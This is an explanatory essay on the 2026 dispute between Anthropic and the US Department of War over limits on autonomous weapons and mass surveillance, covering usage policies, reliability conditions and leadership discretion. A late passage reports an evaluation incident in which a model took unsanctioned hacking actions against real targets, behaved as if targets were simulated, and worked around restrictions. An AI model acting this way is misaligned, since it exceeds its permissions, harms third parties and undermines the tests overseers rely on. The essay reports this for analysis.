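# Can AI companies' limits on weapons and surveillance use be trusted to last when their conditions change?

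## Usage policies and the 2026 dispute over weapons and surveillance

Companies that develop large AI models publish usage policies, also called acceptable use policies, which set rules on what customers may do with the models. Most of the prohibitions concern ordinary abuse such as fraud, malware and harassment, but a few affect state power because they restrict the use of models to build weapons or watch people. In early 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, clashed over two such restrictions with the US Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025. The Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to provide it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government moved to exclude the company from defence work.

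Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It objected to mass surveillance on principle, as a violation of fundamental rights, but it refused to let today's models run a weapon alone because it considered them too unreliable, an objection that better models could remove. Whether either limit can be trusted to last depends partly on those reasons and partly on what kind of document a usage policy is.

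### What a usage policy is, and whom it binds

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* online in November 2026 applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use the chat app, developers who build on Claude, businesses that reach it through a cloud provider, and the end users of those businesses' products. Users may not design, produce or test weapons, write software for targeting or fire control, or mount weapons on drones. They also may not track a person's location, communications or associations without consent, whether in real time or by analysing data collected earlier.

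These rules bind customers through contract. Anthropic's (2024) business terms incorporate the usage policy by reference, require customers to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it, and let Anthropic update it. A usage policy is therefore, strictly, a set of promises that customers make to the company. When people speak of a company's promise to keep its models out of weapons, they mean that the company will leave the rule in place and act when someone breaks it. Anthropic makes neither promise in the policy. It says that it will update the rules as technology and risks change, and that it "may" warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a user whom it suspects of a violation.

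A customer's contract can also replace the public rules. Anthropic says it may tailor restrictions for a government customer if it judges that the contract and the safeguards around it adequately address the possible harm. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page online in December 2025, lists what the company weighs: how well the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers and willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the protections against misuse and error, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use the company might allow, and lists weapons, domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations" among the restrictions that remain.

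The military's terms went further than that example. The fullest public record of them is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit that followed the dispute. By January 2026 the version of the policy for Department work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as analysis. An outsider could not have told from the public pages whether the help page was out of date or Anthropic did not count a government's own operations as malicious. The Department's version always included the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

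Technical safeguards are separate from the written usage policy. They include training that makes a model decline some requests, filters that block outputs, and monitoring that flags suspicious use. Even for ordinary customers, the safeguards and the policy do not coincide. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have violated the policy. For the military, the two hardly overlap. Claude Gov, the set of models Anthropic built for national security customers, has a monitor that records risk scores, but the company cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The District Court called the policy on Department work "a purely contractual limit".

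Finally, a safety framework governs the developer's own conduct. It sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks and what protections it will use as they grow more capable. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts models into safety levels. The usage policy depends on these levels in one respect, because the December 2025 help page limited government exceptions to models at the level called ASL-2.

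### Autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and "any lawful use"

Anthropic's restriction on weapons applies to fully autonomous ones. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defined these as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. Partially autonomous weapons leave a person some part in that decision. Amodei cited those now used in Ukraine as an example and called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy.

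The Pentagon's term "autonomous" covers more weapons than Anthropic's "fully autonomous" appears to. Under the official definition, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lays out the three arrangements specialists usually describe. A person selects the targets (human in the loop), a person watches and can halt an attack (human on the loop), or the weapon proceeds alone (human out of the loop). A drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it is therefore autonomous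 under the Pentagon's definition but, on a natural reading, not fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense.

Some weapons are harder to classify. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that a human has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a human still chose the targets. The same article describes the defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone but, according to the company's chief executive in 2023, wait for an operator to approve each strike. A change of procedure could move such a weapon between the semi-autonomous and autonomous categories, with no new hardware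 or software.

The Department of Defense has its own rules on autonomous weapons. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. This standard does not require a person to control each engagement. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can be enough for a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon. Because the directive is internal policy, the Department can amend it, with notice to the defence committees of Congress within 30 days. Later in 2026, the White House ordered a review of the directive.

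Mass domestic surveillance means monitoring a country's own residents at scale. The dispute is over whether this includes analysis of records that the government already holds or can buy. Amodei's statement focuses on that analysis. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically combine these scattered records into a picture of any person's life, for millions of people at once. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) also identifies analysis of location records as a use Anthropic wanted to rule out.

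The usual terms give little guidance on what counts as prohibited surveillance. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that "whole armies of lawyers" work on what illegal surveillance of Americans means. In the same article, Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, instead offered a simple definition, under which any mass data collection that someone asks an AI to look at is mass surveillance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* points out that OpenAI's usage policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", and the word "unauthorized" may leave monitoring that the law authorises unrestricted.

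An "any lawful use" term, also written as "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", lets the government use the model for anything legal, with no added limits from the supplier. What the term allows therefore depends on what the law forbids and how government lawyers interpret it. The term also allows uses that no statute addresses, including the use of much of the purchased data that worried Amodei.

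### From the July 2025 agreement to the designation

Claude was well established in the US military before the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, largely through contractors such as the data company Palantir. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). Anthropic's award was a two-year agreement to build prototypes. In its own announcement, Anthropic listed "strict usage policies" among the things that made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. By then the Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top secret projects, while its usage restrictions were in force.

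In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for giving staff access to commercial models. According to the District Court, the Department said that Anthropic must remove all its usage restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From early December Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. Michael later testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits.

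On 3 January 2026, US special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Scientific American cites press reports that the forces used Claude through Palantir, and that an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir whether they had. Pentagon officials took the question as a warning that Anthropic might object to particular missions. Anthropic disputed that interpretation, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use.

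On 9 January, six days after the raid, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth turned the negotiating demand into general policy. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) is a strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first", and most of it concerns speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of public release and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. Under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with realism, he directed the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a rule that covered all suppliers.

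Amodei answered Michael on 15 January with a detailed case for the two limits, which he said came from knowledge of how the models fail, not from second-guessing the military. He also defended them publicly in a long essay that month and in a newspaper interview on 12 February. By mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading laboratories for the same terms and was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026) described the limits as "additional protections" that the company wanted. But the court record shows that the limits had been in place for two years and that the Department sought to change them.

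On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was present, and the District Court treated her account as undisputed. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Department had many other suppliers, and that none had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the Department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or else might invoke the Defense Production Act, which it could use to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions.

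Amodei refused on 26 February. In his statement, he called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He said the company could not "in good conscience" agree, but would help the Department move to another provider if it preferred to.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

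A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier's products from sensitive defence systems. Congress created this power for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert such a system, and Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received the designation before. The paperwork followed the announcement, with Michael writing the memorandum that justified the designation on 2 March and Hegseth signing the determination on 3 March. The letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

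The letter was also much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March that the letter covered Defense procurement and that contractors could go on using Claude in their other business. Meanwhile, the Department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that the District Court later ruled for Anthropic under one statute, while an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another.

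### What each side says it was defending

The Department saw the dispute as one over who decides how the military may use AI. Hegseth wrote in a post on 27 February that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Despite the invective, the argument is serious, because voters can remove a president, Congress can forbid a weapon and courts can stop an unlawful search, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote on its usage policy. Michael also raised a practical concern in his memorandum, that a supplier whose terms are stricter than the law might interfere in the middle of an operation. A senior official told Axios that the restrictions left "considerable gray area" and that the Pentagon could not negotiate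 use by use. The Department could hold all these objections without wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited.

Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the Department and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei wrote on 5 March that its limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". On this view, the company was declining to sell its product for two uses, and a customer who wanted those uses could buy elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) defends the limits on the grounds that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. Amodei had gone further on surveillance, arguing that where it is now legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

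Both sides agreed that the government commands the military and may choose its suppliers. They disagreed about whether excluding a category of use in advance limits the product or gives the seller a veto over the buyer. Anthropic's description fits the contract language better, and the District Court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the usage restrictions. But the offer that Michael described from the December meeting is in some tension with that description, because a company that considers requests for exceptions by telephone, in real time, would be making a decision about operations with each request.

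The Department's appeal to law is strong where legislators have decided the question, but it also has gaps. Much of the restraint the Department could cite on autonomous weapons was a directive that it writes for itself, and by Amodei's account, no warrant requirement covered purchased data.

### Wording, interpretation and enforcement

A restriction of this kind can hold or give way in three places, and one may fail while the others stand.

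The wording is the text of the restriction, whether it appears in a public policy or a contract. Anthropic's public ban on weapons work is broad, but in the talks over GenAI.mil the company was willing to drop all but two of its restrictions for one customer without changing its public policy. Someone checking whether a promise has changed would need to see the contract as well as the website.

What a usage policy prohibits depends on how people interpret it, and the interpretation can change while the text stays the same. Asaro gives the example of two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly use AI to generate long lists of targets that a human operator approves before a strike. A weapon that relies on such a list is not fully autonomous, because a person took part in the decision. But the AI has done most of the choosing, and the person may not check each name carefully.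 A supplier that prohibits fully autonomous weapons could let its model generate these lists and truthfully say that it had kept its rule. It could also keep a rule against surveillance while its model searches records the government has bought, if the parties decide that such searches don't count as surveillance.

Enforcing a limit requires someone to be able to detect a breach and stop it. Once a Claude model is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. According to press accounts, an Anthropic executive had to ask a contractor after the Maduro raid whether Claude had been involved. The wording of the two limits did not change during February 2026, but Anthropic could not have checked for itself at any point that month whether the Department was following them.

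## How stated conditions such as reliability end a restriction

If a company restricts a use of its AI because of some fact about the world, it can lift the restriction without going back on its word once that fact changes. So it matters which fact the company names. Four kinds of reason appear in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, and Amodei used all of them within two days: a moral principle, the technology's current unreliability, the state of the law, and what rivals or foreign adversaries do.

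### The wording of Anthropic's two limits

Amodei explained the limits in his written statement of 26 February 2026 and in a television interview the next day, a few hours after Hegseth announced the designation. CBS News published the interview as *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

Amodei's statement begins with two separate reasons for having limits. In a narrow set of cases, he wrote, AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The first reason supports the limit on surveillance. He wrote that using AI for mass domestic surveillance "is incompatible with democratic values", and nothing in that sentence limits the claim to the present. He was as firm on television, where he called such surveillance an abuse of the government's authority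 "even where it's technically legal" and added, "that one we can rule out".

Almost every reason he gave for the weapons restriction refers to the present. Fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", he wrote, but "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that without oversight such weapons could not match the judgment of trained troops, and that they would need guardrails "which don't exist today". In the interview he said that Anthropic was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons" and that the reliability "is not there yet". He also told CBS News that the company had offered to help the Department develop these weapons and prototype them in a sandbox (a closed test environment). Anthropic was therefore offering to help create the conditions under which its own restriction would end. By his account, the Department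 was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the beginning.

Some of Amodei's remarks that evening don't fit this division. He listed among "fundamental principles" both the right not to be spied on and "the right for our military officers to make decisions about war themselves" without turning them over completely to a machine. If officers have that right, a fully autonomous weapon would be unacceptable however low its error rate. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'*, quotes him as saying that crossing either red line would be "contrary to American values". The written statement and his direct answer about not being categorically opposed are probably better evidence of the company's position than phrases from a long interview on a hard day. But once the models had improved, people at Anthropic could still quote the interview to argue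 for keeping the weapons limit, or the statement to argue for dropping it.

In an online forum's discussion of Amodei's statement, a commenter called quinn wrote on 27 February that it was weird for one red line to express a moral conviction while the other was only a matter of timing. Quinn read Amodei as saying fairly plainly that Anthropic would be happy to power weapons with no human in the loop once the models were reliable enough. Quinn worried that some Anthropic employees and some signatories of an open letter had not noticed this and would disagree if they had.

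Quinn is right about the wording on reliability, though the comment doesn't address the oversight condition. Anthropic's defenders can reply that an honest conditional promise is better than a false absolute one. Amodei evidently believes that democracies may one day need these weapons, so if he had promised never to supply them, he would have half expected to break that promise. A conditional promise at least warns the people who rely on it that the restriction may end. It also keeps the company closer to its own expertise. "I think we are a good judge of what our models can do reliably", Amodei told CBS. A supplier can more easily defend saying that its product isn't fit for a purpose than telling an elected government which weapons are immoral.

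The reply successfully defends Amodei's candour, but it is less help to anyone trying to rely on the limit, because notice is useful only if people can tell when the condition has changed.

### How each of the four bases can lapse

A principle is the most durable basis for a restriction, since no test result, statute or foreign weapon can make it false. It lapses when the people who hold it change their minds or leave, or, less noticeably, when they redraw what it covers. Amodei's principle applies to surveillance that is both domestic and on a mass scale, and he supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". Counterintelligence often concerns people inside the country, and an agency that intercepts foreigners' messages will also pick up some from Americans. Someone has to decide whether a given programme counts as domestic, and a company could count fewer and fewer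 programmes as domestic while sincerely holding the same principle. Amodei also left a small opening when he told CBS that Anthropic could study whether the last 1% of military uses, by which he had earlier meant the two it refused, could be carried out consistently with its values. He was probably thinking of weapons, since he had just ruled out surveillance.

A restriction based on a technology's unreliability ends when the technology becomes reliable enough, and the company that set the restriction is itself working to improve the technology. Nobody can say how long that will take. The reason also fits Anthropic's restriction only loosely. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that the attention to human oversight and companies' red lines hides the more basic problem that generative AI is inaccurate and fabricates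 outputs. Armed forces use it in decision-support systems, which help people choose targets, as well as in weapons that act alone. If inaccuracy is the reason for refusing, it also counts against a target list that an officer approves. Anthropic can fairly answer that the officer is there to catch the errors, to the extent that the officer checks. A company that applied the reliability argument consistently would restrict more than Anthropic does now, but might restrict less later as the technology improved.

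Some company limits depend on existing law, while others are meant to cover gaps in it. According to City News Service, OpenAI's contract ties its limit on autonomous weapons to law, regulation and Department policy, so officials can loosen the limit by loosening those rules. Amodei made nearly the opposite argument, that the law is out of date and a company has to keep its limits in place until legislators act. He told CBS that the government's analysis of purchased data is legal because neither Congress nor the courts that interpret the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, have caught up with the technology. He also said that a standoff between a private company and the Pentagon was "not tenable" in the long term and that setting the rules was Congress's job.

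The argument that the law is outdated holds only until Congress updates the law. If Congress bans the analysis of purchased data, Anthropic's limit becomes largely redundant for that use. But if Congress debates the practice and authorises it, the argument would no longer support the limit, because elected representatives would have considered the new technology and made a decision. Anthropic would then have only its principle to justify refusing something the legislature had just approved. Amodei's phrase "even where it's technically legal" suggests that the principle would survive this, but he was talking about a law that nobody had updated, which is easier to defy than a new one. The interviewer also objected that Congress could never keep pace if AI kept improving so quickly. Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once", because few issues need legislation.

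Adversaries' behaviour is used mainly as a reason to drop a limit. Amodei said that adversaries may at some point have fully autonomous weapons, that democracies might then need them for their defence, and that he was concerned "we may need to keep up". He did not extend this to surveillance, which in his view does nothing to help the United States catch up with anyone. The weapons limit therefore depends on both what adversaries have and how reliable the models are, and these could conflict. If China fielded such weapons while American models were still unreliable, there would be a reason to drop the limit even though the reliability condition had not been met.

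Amodei responded to this kind of pressure by saying that the country has to "fight in the right way". He drew a comparison with war crimes, which an enemy's crimes would not excuse, but added that he was not putting autonomous weapons in that category. His answer gives some reason to think he would wait for reliable weapons, but it doesn't settle whether reliability would outweigh the need to match an adversary. In a crisis, officials would argue that an unreliable weapon is better than none. Their evidence about what the adversary had built would come largely from secret intelligence, which the public could not check and the company might see only in part.

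### Whether the oversight condition outlasts reliability

If the models become reliable, whether any of the weapons limit remains depends on what Amodei meant by oversight, which he described in two ways.

In the written statement, he introduced oversight with the words "in addition", which makes it a separate condition. But he then wrote that without proper oversight, the weapons cannot be relied upon to show the critical judgment that professional troops exercise every day. If oversight is meant to make up for a machine's poor judgment, it becomes less necessary as that judgment improves. On this interpretation, the two conditions are the same, and a good enough model satisfies both.

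In the interview, Amodei described a problem that better models would not solve. Human soldiers belong to a chain of accountability, which assumes that each of them will use common sense. He asked viewers to imagine an army of 10 million drones that one person or a small group coordinates. "Concentrating power that much doesn't work", he said, and people would need to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no". A soldier can refuse an order to fire on a crowd of protesters, but a drone that is highly reliable in the engineering sense does exactly what its operator commands. Oversight of the people who command the drones therefore becomes more important as reliability improves.

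The second interpretation is the better argument and makes the limit much stronger, but it is less clear whether Anthropic has committed to it. On television, Amodei asked for "a conversation" about oversight, which is an easy condition to meet, and said that the concern "doesn't mean we shouldn't have this fleet". The written demand for "proper guardrails" is firmer, but he did not say what those guardrails would be. The company's reply to Hegseth's announcement, published the same day as the interview, based the weapons limit on reliability alone.

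The Department could also claim that proper oversight already exists, presenting its own directive on autonomous weapons as the guardrails Amodei wanted. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the Department's rejection of Anthropic's limits is a clear sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That inference is a little hasty, because the Department could reject a supplier's terms and still keep strict rules of its own. But rules that the Department can rewrite would do little to settle who can refuse an order, since the people giving the orders would also control the rules about refusing them.

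The oversight condition can remain in force after models become reliable, but only if Anthropic's leaders choose to read it as a condition about power. Reliability will be measured, however disputed the measure, and contractors will be able to show that it has improved. Nobody has proposed a comparable measure of whether someone in a chain of command could stop an army of drones. If reliability has visibly improved while the oversight condition is still vague, it will be very tempting to treat oversight as a formality.

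### Expiry and revision

A restriction expires when it ends because its stated condition has changed. This is morally very different from a revision, in which the company rewrites the rule or the reason for it. When a restriction expires, the company has done what it told everyone it would do, but people who relied on a rule that was later revised have a complaint, even if the company had good grounds for changing it.

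Suppose that in 2028 Anthropic announces that its models are now reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and signs a contract to supply them for that use. The restriction has expired if the models have reached the standard that Anthropic's leaders had in mind in 2026. It has been revised if the models have improved only somewhat and the leaders, under pressure from a customer, have come to think the old standard was too strict. The press release could be identical in both cases. Even the leaders might not be sure which had happened, because an unwritten standard can loosen gradually without anyone deciding to lower it.

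Telling the two apart would require a threshold, a test of whether the models have reached it, and someone to judge the result. Amodei named none of these, which by default leaves the judgment to Anthropic's leaders. He objected to much the same thing in the Department's drafts. He told CBS that one version appeared to accept Anthropic's terms but did not concede anything "in any meaningful way" because it included language such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate". A limit that lasts until Anthropic considers its models reliable leaves Anthropic similar discretion. The Department would have been judging its own conduct, while Anthropic would be judging its own product, but in both cases the party that would gain from lifting the limit decides when to lift it.

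Outsiders would have some clues about whether a restriction had expired or been revised. Test results that the company published well before a contract would suggest expiry, while an announcement a few days after a government ultimatum would suggest revision. A change in the stated reason should be the clearest sign of revision, but the company could dispute it. If Anthropic lifted the limit because an adversary had fielded autonomous weapons, while its own models were no more reliable than before, it would look like the company had revised a limit based on reliability. Yet Amodei said from the start that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and the company could quote him to argue that this need had always been part of its reasoning. Giving several reasons for a restriction makes it sound better supported, but also makes it easier for the company to claim that circumstances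 have changed when it has really changed its mind.

### What "reliable enough" could mean

The missing threshold is not a technicality, as a small calculation makes clear. All the error rates in it are invented.

Suppose that an autonomous weapon makes about 1,000 serious errors, such as attacking a civilian, per million engagements, and that human crews in the same conditions make 2,000. The weapon would pass a test that only requires it to make fewer errors than humans, but it would make 100 times as many as an absolute limit of 10 per million allows.

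Both tests are reasonable interpretations of "reliable enough", and Amodei's statement contains support for each. His comparison with the judgment of professional troops points to the human standard. His promise not to knowingly provide a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk" points to a far stricter one, which would rule out every weapon if taken literally. The two tests differ by a factor of 200, and Anthropic could lift or keep its restriction anywhere in that range and be consistent with what it had said.

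Choosing a threshold is only half of the work, because someone must also show that the weapon meets it. Take the strict test, and call the true chance of an error in one engagement *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through *n* of them without any error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 100,000, testers need a run so long that a weapon with exactly that error rate would have had no more than a 5% chance of completing it cleanly:

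(1 − 0.00001)^*n* ≤ 0.05

The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error. Showing with 95% confidence that the weapon's error rate is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 error-free trials, or about 474,000 trials if one error occurred. The human standard takes far fewer trials to meet, since ten errors in 10,000 trials would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the weapon's true error rate was below 1 in 500. A supplier or a general in a hurry therefore has a practical reason to prefer the looser test, regardless of which test they think is right.

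Even 300,000 trials without a failure would only support a claim about conditions like those tested. A weapon that performs perfectly in open desert by day may fail in a crowded city in the rain, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out. It is also hard to make the trials independent. Thousands of simulated engagements that vary a few basic scenarios provide much less information than the same number of independent ones. In the field, if a thousand drones run one model and it mistakes a certain farm vehicle for a missile launcher, all of them will make the same mistake. Human crews make errors too, but seldom the same one everywhere at once. Test results apply only to the version tested. Strictly, each new version would need its own trials, which would be hard to fit into Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models.

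Relying on an error rate also means assuming that failures are slips, in which the system tries to do the right thing and gets it wrong. Events in July 2026 gave reason to doubt this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder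 cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

None of this involved weapons, and in the AISI test Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. But the model's skill made its conduct serious, so a more capable model is not automatically more dependable. The finding also complicates testing, because Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A weapon's trials would take place largely in simulation. If a model's behavior depends on whether it believes the people in front of it are real, a clean record in those trials could be poor evidence of how it would behave on the battlefield. AISI (2026) notes that such questions matter more as models take on long tasks without human supervision, and a fully autonomous weapon would be an extreme case of that. On the evidence available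 in October 2026, the condition Amodei stated in February still held, even though the models had become much more capable since then.

### If-then commitments work in the opposite direction

AI companies' safety frameworks contain another kind of conditional promise that is easy to confuse with a reliability condition. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls these promises if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are.

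The primer calls a capability that triggers a commitment a tripwire. Its example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has that ability, the company may release it only if determined users would reliably fail to extract that advice. The company must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If it can't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

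An if-then commitment adds protections as models become more capable, whereas a reliability condition such as Anthropic's removes one. The restriction on autonomous weapons therefore loosens as the technology grows more powerful, although someone who hears that a company has "conditions" on dangerous uses may assume that they tighten.

Tripwires and reliability conditions also require different evidence. To show that a model is still far from a tripwire, testers can set it a task easier than the dangerous one, such as answering questions about biology. If the model does badly on the easy task, it very probably can't manage the hard one, so the easier test can be enough. Testers can also leave a margin for error by applying the protections when the model comes near the tripwire. Reliability can't be shown with an easier task, because success on an easy task is only weak evidence of success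 on a hard one. This is why the strict test in the example above needed 300,000 trials.

The reliability condition is in one respect more cautious than an if-then commitment, because the weapons restriction stays in force until the company has evidence that the model is reliable. An if-then commitment does little until someone detects the relevant capability, so a company that tests badly may continue without the protections it needs. The reliability condition keeps this advantage only as long as the company insists on good evidence before it declares a model reliable.

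Another advantage of if-then commitments is that outsiders can usually see when a company revises them. Their quality varies. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2024 that Google DeepMind's framework left the protections for each capability level to be chosen case by case. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified the protections for each of its levels and included a commitment to pause if they were not ready. When Anthropic loosened that policy in February 2026, in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, readers could compare the old and new texts and see that the promise had changed. No dangerous capability had disappeared, and Anthropic cited competitive pressure as a reason for changing the rule. People could still dispute its motive, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* reports with skepticism the company's denial that the change was related to the Pentagon talks.

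A company could write a reliability condition in the same explicit form. It would permit an autonomous weapon only in stated conditions where the system had stayed below a stated error rate, and only while named people had the power to stop it. The restriction would return if a later version of the model exceeded that error rate or if those people lost that power. Amodei's wording in February 2026 includes no error rate or list of conditions, and it leaves open whether the restriction would return after Anthropic had lifted it.

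## Leadership discretion over exceptions, interpretation and revision

Amodei named no threshold for reliability, so it is up to Anthropic's leaders to decide when the weapons restriction ends. They also need no one else's consent to exempt a customer from any rule in the usage policy, interpret the rule, or rewrite it. How they have used this discretion since 2024 gives some indication of how they might use it on weapons and surveillance.

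### Exceptions for government customers

A single sentence of the policy lets Anthropic make exceptions. It allows contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and the safeguards around it adequately mitigate the harms the policy addresses.

Anthropic does not specify who decides whether to grant a government an exception. It could be Amodei, the board or a manager on the policy team, and no second person has to agree. Anthropic also does not limit which governments qualify or which rules a contract may waive. The wording alone would allow it to exempt an agency from the ban on censorship as easily as from the ban on weapons. It does not commit to publishing the exceptions it grants, or even to saying how many there are.

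An army can be exempted from the weapons rules if the protections are "adequate", but the document doesn't say how to measure that, so an outsider has only that word to judge whether an exemption is justified. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic is much more exact. The November 2026 version has rules for customers who let Claude control machines that could hurt someone, such as a drone flying where people may be present. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or operating area. A delivery company can check whether its drones meet these requirements.

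The factors Anthropic listed on its December 2025 help page clarify this a little. But the company sets no minimum for any of them, so an agency with weak democratic oversight could still qualify if Anthropic judged the rest of its case strong enough. One factor, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, concerns their relationship more than the use itself.

The sentence that allows exceptions to Anthropic's policy has not changed since at least June 2024, but what the company has allowed under it has changed a great deal. The help page's one example is foreign intelligence analysis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the Department of War's terms also covered offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The court did not say when those permissions began. Outsiders can read about them because Anthropic sued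 the government and a judge described the terms in August 2026.

Anthropic was prepared to go further in the GenAI.mil talks, where it agreed to give up all but two of its restrictions. The deal fell through, so this larger exception never took effect, and even if it had, the law would still have limited what the Department could do. But in December 2025 the help page listed the bans on weapons design, censorship and disinformation campaigns as still in place for government customers, while Anthropic's leaders were in talks that ended with them willing to waive all of these for one customer.

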